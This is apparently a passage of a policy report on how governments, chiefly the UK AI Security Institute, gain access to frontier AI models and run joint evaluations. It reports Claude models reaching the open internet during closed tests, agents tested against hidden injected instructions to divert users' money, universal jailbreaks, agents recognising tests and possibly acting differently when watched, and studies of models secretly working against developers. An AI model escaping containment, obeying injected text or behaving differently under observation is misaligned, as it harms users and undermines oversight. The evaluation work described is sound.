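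The test doesn't show what a criminal with an ordinary account could do. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help. An account without safeguards is also worth stealing, and the tester has to keep the model contained. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions an Anthropic review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

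A tester can learn things from internal documents that prompting won't reveal, such as whether the test questions were in the model's training data. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. One of them, Apollo Research, will judge whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo gets records of flagged behaviour and of OpenAI's interventions for this work. Sharing such material puts the developer's trade secrets at risk, and the tester has to trust that the developer hasn't withheld unfavourable documents.

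A copy of the model's weights, its trained parameters, gives a tester the most freedom. The tester can run secret questions on its own computers, retrain the model to see how easily the safeguards come off, and repeat the same test a year later. Having the weights is also the best way to find out what a thief could do with a stolen model. But the developer can never be certain of getting every copy back, and each site that holds the weights is another target for spies. A company that sells its best model has little reason to send the weights abroad when testers could do most of the same work by visiting.

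Visiting testers work on the developer's premises and machines, and the weights stay where they are. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four evaluators, will work at the company and analyse models during training. Visitors can examine whatever the host agrees to show them, but they generally can't use classified questions, because they would have to bring them into the host's building. They are also subject to the host country's rules on foreigners. Since Apollo Research is British, private testers from an allied country may at times see more of an unreleased model than their own government does.

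The timing of access matters as well as its form. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testing an early version gives the developer time to fix what testers find, but the findings may apply to a version that nobody will use. An institute should therefore state with each result which version it tested and how it got access.

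### The American review and the June order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, sets out a voluntary American review procedure. A developer may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The decision depends on a classified test of cyber capabilities that the Treasury and two security agencies develop, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

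Ten days later the government also used compulsion. According to Anthropic's statement of 12 June, a letter that day from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. This account comes from the company whose product was at stake, and the government hasn't published its evidence.

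Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the order ended. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on public sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order blocked it within days.

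AISI had already done its pre-release work by then. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) reports that a British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. The June order therefore shows that Washington can cut off an ally's access to a finished model overnight. The autumn dispute was about the narrower question of whether an ally may test a model before its release.

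### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, only to a set of American organisations. The company announced this restriction and said it was working with the American government to include more partners at home and abroad. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time the company had bypassed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) when releasing a model. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

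The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic. AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September was a good counter-example.

The firmest evidence that AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 is a letter that its director, Henry de Zoete, sent to a parliamentary committee that month, acknowledging this. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Mint reports that he also argued AISI could still test a range of models representing the industry's advances. Testing GPT-6 Astra gives some idea of what the best models can do, but it can't show how well the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 work.

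On 24 September Politico reported, citing an unnamed senior administration official, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

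It is also unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. If that is right, AISI could presumably have used the launched versions like any other customer by the time the story appeared. It would still have lost the chance to test them before launch, and perhaps access to versions without safeguards.

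The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed itself and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, adds that neither the president's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded. Neither government has said when the request was made or withdrawn, and AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since the start of September, so the 17 days between the Politico and Telegraph stories are only a rough measure of how long the restriction lasted.

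Narayan, the AI minister, said on the record on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that Britain had worked with the United States to "retain" its access. The word "retain" fits the government's earlier silence, since ministers had never confirmed any loss of access beyond the one model. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles, where ministers had met technology executives.

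Gemini was an odd example to choose, because the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence for OpenAI came in December, when the company confirmed that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Anthropic's position is less certain. eWeek noted that in September neither Anthropic nor the government would say whether AISI would receive Mythos 5.1 later.

### The case for securing American systems first

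The unnamed official explained the request to Politico, saying the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the models went to partners.

This argument is serious when a model is good at finding flaws in software. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to look for flaws in the state's own systems and found more than 1,000 possible ones. American agencies would expect similar results from testing their own systems, and they need time to fix the flaws they find. Until they do, anyone else with the model could find the same flaws. An ally is less likely to exploit them than an enemy, but a spy or a careless employee inside the ally's institute could still leak the model or its findings.

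The American government also has responsibilities that an ally doesn't share. It has legal authority over the developer, and it would get much of the blame if a model it had seen first went on to damage an American hospital or power company.

Others attribute the request to strategy. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. In that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The Next Web also quotes Preston Byrne, a lawyer, who suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less. His complaint is about a different policy and isn't evidence that AISI's tests put American systems at risk.

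The security argument justifies giving the American government a model early, but it doesn't by itself justify making an ally wait, because American agencies can repair their systems while AISI is testing. The only reason for the delay is the danger of a leak, and the official, as quoted, didn't allege that AISI had ever leaked anything. The official also called the request "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, AISI was still able to test both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release under that policy.

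### What is lost when an ally waits

AISI is a bigger testing body than its American counterpart, so a delay in sending it a model holds up the larger team. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made this point when he called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Defenders can use results like these, but American officials have become less willing to publish them. By September, organisations on both the left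 and the right were asking the Trump administration to release its security framework for AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). If the American review is the only one before a release, people outside the government may never learn the results.

Allied governments also use test results to improve their defences. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and advised them to disconnect any system that does not need to be on the internet. AISI published the results about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so even with early access, the public warning came after the release. Officials can act sooner on a private warning, but each week that testers wait for access delays both the private and the public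 warning.

A second team can also catch the first team's mistakes. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy had given the models a better starting position than intended. AISI found this error itself, but another team may miss its own mistakes.

Chatham House also argues that shutting out allied institutes does not prepare the United States for a crisis that spreads across borders, such as a financial crash, and weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in one. Allies may also decide to rely less on American models. RUSI reports that British companies including BAE Systems and Babcock plan to help design a sovereign frontier model, and that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models. Such projects would probably take years to reduce an ally's dependence substantially, but a government has more reason to pay for them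 after losing access without warning.

The loss from missing pre-release testing can be overstated. RUSI warns against treating early access as a mark of status, since tests before release are only a partial guide to what a model adds in a real operation. Developers concede that many of their own evaluations use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and that the tools around the model can change the scores. An institute without early access can still learn a lot by testing the model after release, if the developer supplies a version with reduced safeguards.

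Together, the two cases support giving the Americans a short head start with a fixed end. The argument for a longer one would be stronger if a model or the findings about it had leaked from an allied institute, or if the American review regularly found flaws that took weeks to fix. It would be weaker if an ally's test found a serious flaw that the Americans had missed.

### Three orders of access

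A developer whose model two governments want to test can let its home government go first, give both access at the same time, or have testers from both work as one team. Suppose an American developer sets aside 21 days for government testing before a release. If the American government goes first and takes 14 days, the other government has 7 days left.

| Order | American testers | Allied testers | Main benefit | Main cost |
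|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home government first | Days 1–14 | Days 15–21 | American agencies can start repairs before anyone abroad has the model | The ally has 7 days, and any overrun shortens them |
| Parallel | Days 1–21 | Days 1–21 | Two independent results before release | The developer supports two teams at once, and two sites must protect their access |
| Shared team | Days 1–21 | Days 1–21 | Both governments learn of a finding immediately | A mistake by the team affects both, and visitors may lack clearance |

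Seven days is very little time for the longest tests. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so ten runs of that length, one after another, would take almost 18 days. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, so ten runs would take about six and a half days and leave half a day to read what the model had done. An institute can run several copies of the test at once, but it then needs more computers and more people to read the records. If the American review ran four days over, the ally would have three days and would probably have to drop the long tests.

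Going second has one advantage. If the developer strengthens the safeguards on day 12 because of what the Americans found, the ally tests something closer to the version the public will get. However, the ally can no longer check the American result, because the two teams have tested different versions. If both teams test at the same time, a change on day 12 interrupts them both, and they have to agree whether to start again or finish with the old version.

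A shared team suits governments with few testers, or a test that needs rare expertise. It also lets the home government easily watch what its ally does with the model. But it produces only one result, so an ally gets no independent check on the American finding. Its foreign members can also lose access to the model immediately, as they would have under the June order.

The real American window could give an ally less time than the invented one. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the 30 days run before a developer's release to trusted partners, not its public release. An ally's time therefore depends on whether it counts as a trusted partner and on how long partners have the model before everyone else. If the developer releases a model to partners and the public on the same day, an ally that waited for the American review to end gets no time with the model before its public release.

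Under the order, developers and the government choose trusted partners together, but the criteria had not yet been developed when the firm wrote. An allied institute should ask to be named as a trusted partner and ask for a limit on American agencies' head start. In the invented example, a three-day head start would give those agencies a first look for emergencies and leave the ally 18 days.

### Consent and legal power

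AISI's access depends on consent, and British politicians have been asking whether that is enough. In July 2025, when asked about statutory powers for the institute, the government said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. She also asked how confident the government was in developers' own testing before release (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, called for compulsory independent testing.

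The European Union has gone furthest towards forcing developers to cooperate. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU. It can request access to the model, including the source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

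On paper, the AI Office can demand deeper access than AISI can count on. Its powers are also public, whereas the American review uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government sees. RUSI considers this the main difference between the two. A developer can read in the Act what the Commission may ask for, and can challenge a demand in court.

It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has used either power since August. In the best-known case of European access in 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated with Anthropic for months before it began testing Mythos 5 in September. It got access later than the Americans and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

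The Act would have been little help with Mythos 5.1, because the Commission's powers apply to models on the EU market and Anthropic was offering this one only to American organisations. A British law would face the same difficulty. Before a release, a developer can avoid foreign testing requirements by not offering the model abroad. Legal power is therefore most useful after a release, when a regulator can insist on testing a model that people are already using and the developer has sales to lose.

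The two kinds of power can also conflict. If the US government forbade a company to show a model to foreigners while the EU demanded an evaluation, the company would have to break one government's rules or withdraw the model from the European market. An American company would almost certainly obey the US government. Compulsion has a drawback even without such a conflict. RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

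AISI relies on developers' consent, but it could still negotiate better terms. Its agreements could set a minimum number of days with each model before release, with an exception only when the developer's government has issued a written order for a delay. The request that the White House reportedly made in September would not qualify, because a company can refuse a request. The agreements could also require a developer to tell AISI within a day or two if a government asks it to withhold a model. AISI would then have known in early September whether Anthropic or the US government had made the decision on Mythos 5.1, and British ministers would have known whom to lobby.

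## Designing and running a joint test

Once testers have a model, the institutes must agree on how to test it. The Network has run three joint exercises, which the organisers treated mainly as practice in testing methods. The models are now old, so this section uses their scores only as evidence about how to test.

### The steps

Suppose AISI and AI Norway want to know whether two open-weight models refuse dangerous requests as reliably in Norwegian as in English. They could proceed as follows.

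1. Choose the question, the models and the tasks. Both sides write down the question and who will use the answer. They agree on the exact version of each model, because a compressed copy or a different hosting company can change the results. They include harmless requests too, since otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.
2. Divide the work by skill, with some overlap. AI Norway supplies native speakers and AISI runs the models, but both run the same thirty requests themselves. A fault in either set-up will then probably show up as a gap between their results.
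3. Fix the protocol in writing before the first run. It covers the instructions to the model, any tools, the number of attempts, the limit on the length of replies and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. It also says how to score an answer and what to do with one that nobody can score.
4. Translate the tasks, and ask a second native speaker to check them. The translators have to preserve the intent of each request, which may mean changing names, companies and references to the law.
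5. Run a small trial, read the transcripts, correct the protocol and then run the full test several times.
6. Score the answers. A language model acting as a judge can label everything. Human readers then label everything or a random sample without seeing the judge's labels. With 300 requests in two languages and two models, there are 1,200 answers. At two minutes each, reading them all takes 40 hours, before anyone checks anyone else's labels.
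7. Reconcile the results. The institutes exchange code and logs and trace each gap to its cause. They shouldn't just average two conflicting scores, because one may simply be wrong.
8. Publish the method, the corrections and the failures along with the scores. The partners should already have agreed in step 3 on a date and on what to withhold.

The Network's exercises followed roughly this order, though it learned the reasons for several of the steps only by skipping them.

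| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institutes | Britain, Singapore, United States | Singapore and Japan (languages); Britain (cyber) | Singapore (leaks and fraud); Britain (cyber) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; only Mistral Large for cyber | Two unnamed agents; two unnamed models for cyber |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual knowledge | Harmful and harmless requests; cyber tasks | Leaks and fraud by agents; hacking challenges |
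| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10, plus some translated cyber tasks | 9 for leaks and fraud |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 requests per language; 130,800 cyber attempts | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking challenges, usually with ten attempts each |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | One model judge and human readers | Two model judges and human readers; hidden text for the hacking challenges |
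| Main scores | 73.3 to 82.7 for one model on the same reading test | On average, 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | On average, agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks |

### November 2024: one model, three scores

For the pilot, the three institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and public benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions. At least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The organisers accepted this because they wanted to study the testing process. Their experts met weekly in October and November.

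On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples. Yet Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, compared with 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States.

The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's reply in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. If the limit is too low, the model can run out of room before it states the answer, even when it is solving the problem correctly. The corrections raised Singapore's score to 96.2 per cent and cut the error rate from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, so more than half of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test set-up.

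The reading test, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the given passage cannot answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The institutes reported an F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here, precision is the share of words in the model's answer that match the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model included. A rambling answer may have high recall but will have low precision.

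This time each institute deliberately wrote its own prompts. Britain gave basic instructions without examples and scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and scored 77.5. The United States gave no examples, but it asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving them. It scored 82.7. Because the United States changed several things at once, nobody can tell from these scores how much each change helped.

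None of the three scores is wrong. Britain's score is closer to what a casual user would get, while the American score is closer to what a determined user would get, which matters more in a test for dangerous capabilities. The organisers suggested reporting the range of scores across different levels of effort.

Only the United States ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the Americans had written the worked examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

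### February 2025: the same requests in ten languages

The next exercise used those speakers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated requests from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 251 attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148 requests about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes used only part of the set for some languages.

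Singapore ran the tests. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and speakers at the institutes checked its judgments. Where a speaker disagreed with the model, the human label counted.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against the trick requests. For at least one model, only about 50 per cent of responses to these requests in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. But English was not always the safest language. It did worse than other languages on privacy, trailing the best one by about 14 percentage points for one model.

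#### When translation changes the test

One request in English asked the model to help "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds far more innocent. In another task, the model was supposed to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but a translator had changed it to the Malay "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" isn't an English word.

Even a perfectly translated prompt can be a bad test if the law differs between countries. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request for copyrighted text involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so the request was harmless and a refusal would have been overcautious.

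The models also often replied in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese requests entirely in English and another 42 per cent entirely in Mandarin. One answered more than 75 per cent of the Telugu requests in English. The institute can learn something from such a result about how the model treats Telugu speakers, but little about whether it can safely discuss a dangerous subject in Telugu.

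#### How much the judge missed

The model judge disagreed with human readers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of Telugu and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin. The disagreement rate was above 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreement occurred when the tested model began with a warning but still gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

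These overall rates make the judge look better than it was. Japan's institute put 400 requests about crime, privacy and intellectual property to both models and published a full breakdown of the results. Human readers found 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable. The judge caught 52 of these and missed 59, or 53 per cent. Because most answers were acceptable, the judge could miss over half of the unacceptable ones and still agree with the human readers on more than 90 per cent of all answers.

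The judge was poor at catching harmful answers, which is the main requirement for a screening tool. Japan's team still thought it showed promise for screening, because humans agreed with every answer it flagged. Its true performance may have been worse than measured, because the Japanese readers could see its verdicts while making their own and may have been influenced by them.

#### The cyber tests, and what changed next

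Britain led a second strand, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Mistral Large attempted 40 tasks from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, ten times each in English and Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. It also answered 13,000 questions from a French benchmark ten times each. The published summary gives no scores for either test.

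The members applied a lesson from the pilot, which had used two platforms. They agreed on their prompts at the outset and used only Inspect. This saved time later because they didn't have to work out whether a difference in results came from the model or the software.

For the third exercise, the organisers added a second model judge and moved the judges' verdicts to a separate sheet. They also asked readers to record whether an answer was coherent, invented facts or switched languages. They had advised running each language several times, but the results on leaks and fraud again came from one run per model and language.

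### July 2025: testing agents

The Network published the third exercise on 17 July 2025, during its meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report.

In the strand on leaks and fraud, each agent got a task and a choice of simulated tools, such as a mailbox or a bank transfer. Readers judged every step it took as well as the final answer. There were three kinds of task:

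- In a malicious task, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- In an injection task, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to someone else. The agent passed if it didn't follow the hidden instruction. It failed if it refused the user's request.
- In a risky but innocent task, the user might ask the agent to post some messages from a file, one of which contained a password. The agent had to leave the password out or ask what to do.

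The larger agent, Model A, passed 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, Model B, passed 14 to 35 per cent. These rates were well below those for the chatbots in February. The models and tasks had also changed, so the exercise doesn't show how much of the drop came from testing agents instead of chatbots.

The overall pass rate also combines three skills. The Japanese institute counted Model B as passing 33 per cent of the malicious tasks in English but only 8 per cent of the injection tasks. A bank choosing an agent to read customers' emails should care mostly about the injection result. France's institute recommended reporting the three kinds of task separately.

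#### Incapable or safe?

Translators now had to adapt software as well as text. If they changed a person's name in the task, they also had to change it in the tool that looked the person up, or the tool failed. Lookups sometimes failed even when the names were translated consistently, because an agent converted a Telugu name back into English letters and the tool found no match.

Such failures can make an agent look safe when it isn't, if an institute counts only completed harm. Canada's testers found that agents working in Farsi often attempted harmful tasks but only partly completed them, because they couldn't use the tools properly. The testers expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

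Korea's institute compared results on the same tasks in English and Korean. Of the 112 tasks that passed in English, 50 failed in Korean, while only nine tasks failed in English but passed in Korean. Comparing results task by task gives stronger evidence of a difference than comparing two overall averages, although some of the gap may still come from translation.

#### Two judges were no substitute for people

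UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one model judge disagreed with human readers on about 23 per cent of the agents' work and the other on about 28 per cent. The judges had more to misread in agents' work than in chatbots' answers. Some agents began a harmful task, then stopped to ask for more details. Humans counted that as a failure because the agent had already started to help, but a model judge might count it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished.

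The judges were generally too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human readers. An institute therefore needs human labels in each language, because taking a few points off every score can't correct for the bias.

#### Which settings mattered

In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models, E and F, on Cybench's 40 challenges and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The agent had to find a hidden piece of text to prove it had solved each challenge. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

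The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5 per cent of the Intercode challenges but only 10.5 per cent of those in Cybench. Extra instructions to reason step by step did not help either model overall.

When the institutes raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different commands on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39 per cent. Model F hardly changed, probably because other settings limited its randomness. In the other strand, Korea's institute ran Model A at eleven temperatures and found no significant effect. Testers should therefore do a quick trial of temperature settings with each new model instead of reusing one that worked on the last.

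The testers also doubled the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), but the agent solved almost nothing more. The transcripts showed Model E repeating the same plan, although it had seemed to need a higher limit because it had reached the limit in 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts. Stronger models may make better use of the extra tokens, so the finding does not justify a low limit today. Running each challenge several times reduced the uncertainty in the scores over the first five attempts, after which it levelled off.

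### American participation, and a fourth exercise

The United States co-led the pilot, but neither full report on the later exercises lists it among the participants. However, the February 2025 summary credits it with input and analysis on the cyber tests, and in July the testers used a version of Cybench that the American centre had built.

None of the published accounts explains the change. It followed the change of administration in January 2025, which may be the reason, but the American centre still hosted the Network's meeting that December. Limited staff or a preference for working directly with developers could also explain it.

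The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise. Its members have since turned some of what they learned into guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Joint tests before a release

The British and American institutes took a different approach in late 2024, when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. They wanted to learn about those models, so they couldn't spend two months working out why their scores differed.

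The two institutes tested Anthropic's model on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested its safeguards. Within those subjects, each relied largely on its own tests and compared the new model with earlier ones. This let them test more in a short time and keep their most sensitive questions to themselves, but with little overlap, an error like Singapore's in the pilot is harder to notice.

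Britain and the United States published joint reports that named the models and gave their scores but left out dangerous details. The reports also don't cover what developers changed in response to the results. The Network has published its methods at length but has not disclosed which model got which score.

In later work on safeguards, the two institutes attacked successive versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems over several months. Both companies described the work in September 2025. By their accounts, the testers had found ways around safeguards against biological misuse and ways for an outsider to take control of an agent. The companies fixed individual flaws, and Anthropic also redesigned part of its safeguards after testers found a universal jailbreak. Neither company published enough detail for someone to repeat the attacks.

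The companies wrote these descriptions themselves and had reason to present the work as a success. Still, repeated testing with a developer seems best when the aim is to fix a product. When institutes have only a week or two before a release, they should divide the subjects and run one small test in common. A full joint exercise on an open-weight model is better for training staff and finding faults in the methods.

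### The usual failures and their signs

Faults in the test itself can cause a model to fail. In one Intercode challenge, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or time-outs, in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. A better agent might have worked around many of these faults, but the scores probably understated what both models could do.

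Agents may also notice that a test is artificial. One filled in an application with a false identity and then said that people should use such simulations responsibly. Testers counted at least seven cases like this in English. An agent may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks nothing is at stake, or better if it infers that someone is watching.

Other failures occur after the test, when institutes report different results. Seah and colleagues include chapters by several institutes, which give Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1, 59.5 and about 60 per cent. On the 25 risky but innocent tasks in English, Model B passed 28 per cent by Japan's count and 12 per cent by Australia's, a difference of four tasks. The institutes may have treated hard-to-score answers differently, or the people reading the answers may have disagreed.

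The cyber strand's conclusions contain a plainer mistake. In the analysis, higher temperatures worsened Model E's performance, but the recommendations list Model F as the one affected, and AISI repeated the error in its summary. An official who read only the summary would be wrong about both models.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The software cuts off or misreads answers | A strong model fails easy questions | Read a sample of wrong answers before comparing scores |
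| The test environment is broken | Many attempts stop at the same step | Have a person solve each task first |
| Testers mistake incompetence for safety | Many unfinished or irrelevant answers count as passes | Score ability and safety separately |
| A translation changes the request | A few tasks have opposite results in two languages | Ask a second native speaker to compare them |
| The model judge misses harm | Most of its disagreements with people are in the lenient direction | Count how many harmful answers it missed |
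| The agent recognises the test | It mentions a simulation or an exercise | Make the tools and data more realistic |
| Institutes count differently | Totals for the same runs don't match | Use one script and one rule for unscorable answers |
| A summary contradicts the analysis | Labels or directions don't match the charts | Have someone from another institute check it |
| Nobody uses the result | The plan names no recipient or decision | Name both before choosing the tasks |

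## Making results from different institutes comparable

When institutes test a model together, they can exchange code and logs until they know why their scores differ. More often, each institute tests the model separately and an official receives two reports. If the model scores 62 per cent on a set of cyber tasks in one report and 54 per cent in the other, the official has to work out whether the institutes disagree about the model or only measured it differently.

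### Why competent institutes get different scores

Two institutes may not have tested quite the same model. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and a company that hosts an open-weight model may limit how much text the model can take in. In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES warns that an institute running the model on its own computers can also weaken it by accident, for example by formatting the conversation in a way the model didn't see in training.

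Results also depend on the model's settings. Many models let the tester choose how much reasoning they do before answering, and more reasoning generally improves scores, especially in advanced mathematics. Even with the temperature set to zero, answers vary a little, partly because providers process requests in batches.

For agents, the budget can matter more than either. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), draft American guidance gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example limit, counting both what an agent reads and what it writes. An institute that counted only what the agent writes would allow far more work under the same limit. NAAIMES cites AISI research on cyber tasks in which larger budgets raised success rates, but doubling the limit made almost no difference in the Network's 2025 exercise. No standard correction can therefore convert a score from one budget to another. Under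 a time limit, a slow server also leaves the agent with fewer steps.

Scores also differ when institutes give a model different tools or put different amounts of effort into elicitation. An agent with a debugger will find flaws that the same model misses with only a command line. Extra work on the prompts can also raise a score, as it probably did for the American team in the Network's 2024 reading test.

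Institutes can get different scores from identical transcripts if they count repeated attempts differently. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task at each attempt, and gets five attempts per task, an institute that averages all the attempts reports about 30 per cent. If it counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, it reports 83 per cent, because the chance of five failures is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. If it requires at least three successes, it reports 16 per cent. Another model might always solve the same 30 tasks out of 100 and never the rest, and it would score 30 per cent under all three rules. The "any attempt" figure is more useful to an official worried about attackers, who can keep trying, while repeated success matters more to a bank that wants to rely on an agent.

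Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model solves 54 of 100 tasks and refuses ten, its score is 54 per cent if the institute counts refusals as failures and 60 per cent if the institute leaves them out.

Errors in the tasks are harder to spot from scores alone. If both institutes use the same broken task, both scores are too low by the same amount, so no gap appears until one institute repairs the task.

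Results become harder to compare as tests become more realistic. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, explains that moving from testing a model to testing a system, and then several agents, adds many more sources of variance. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that when an agent does better or worse, it is hard to tell which component is responsible.

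### What members agreed in San Diego

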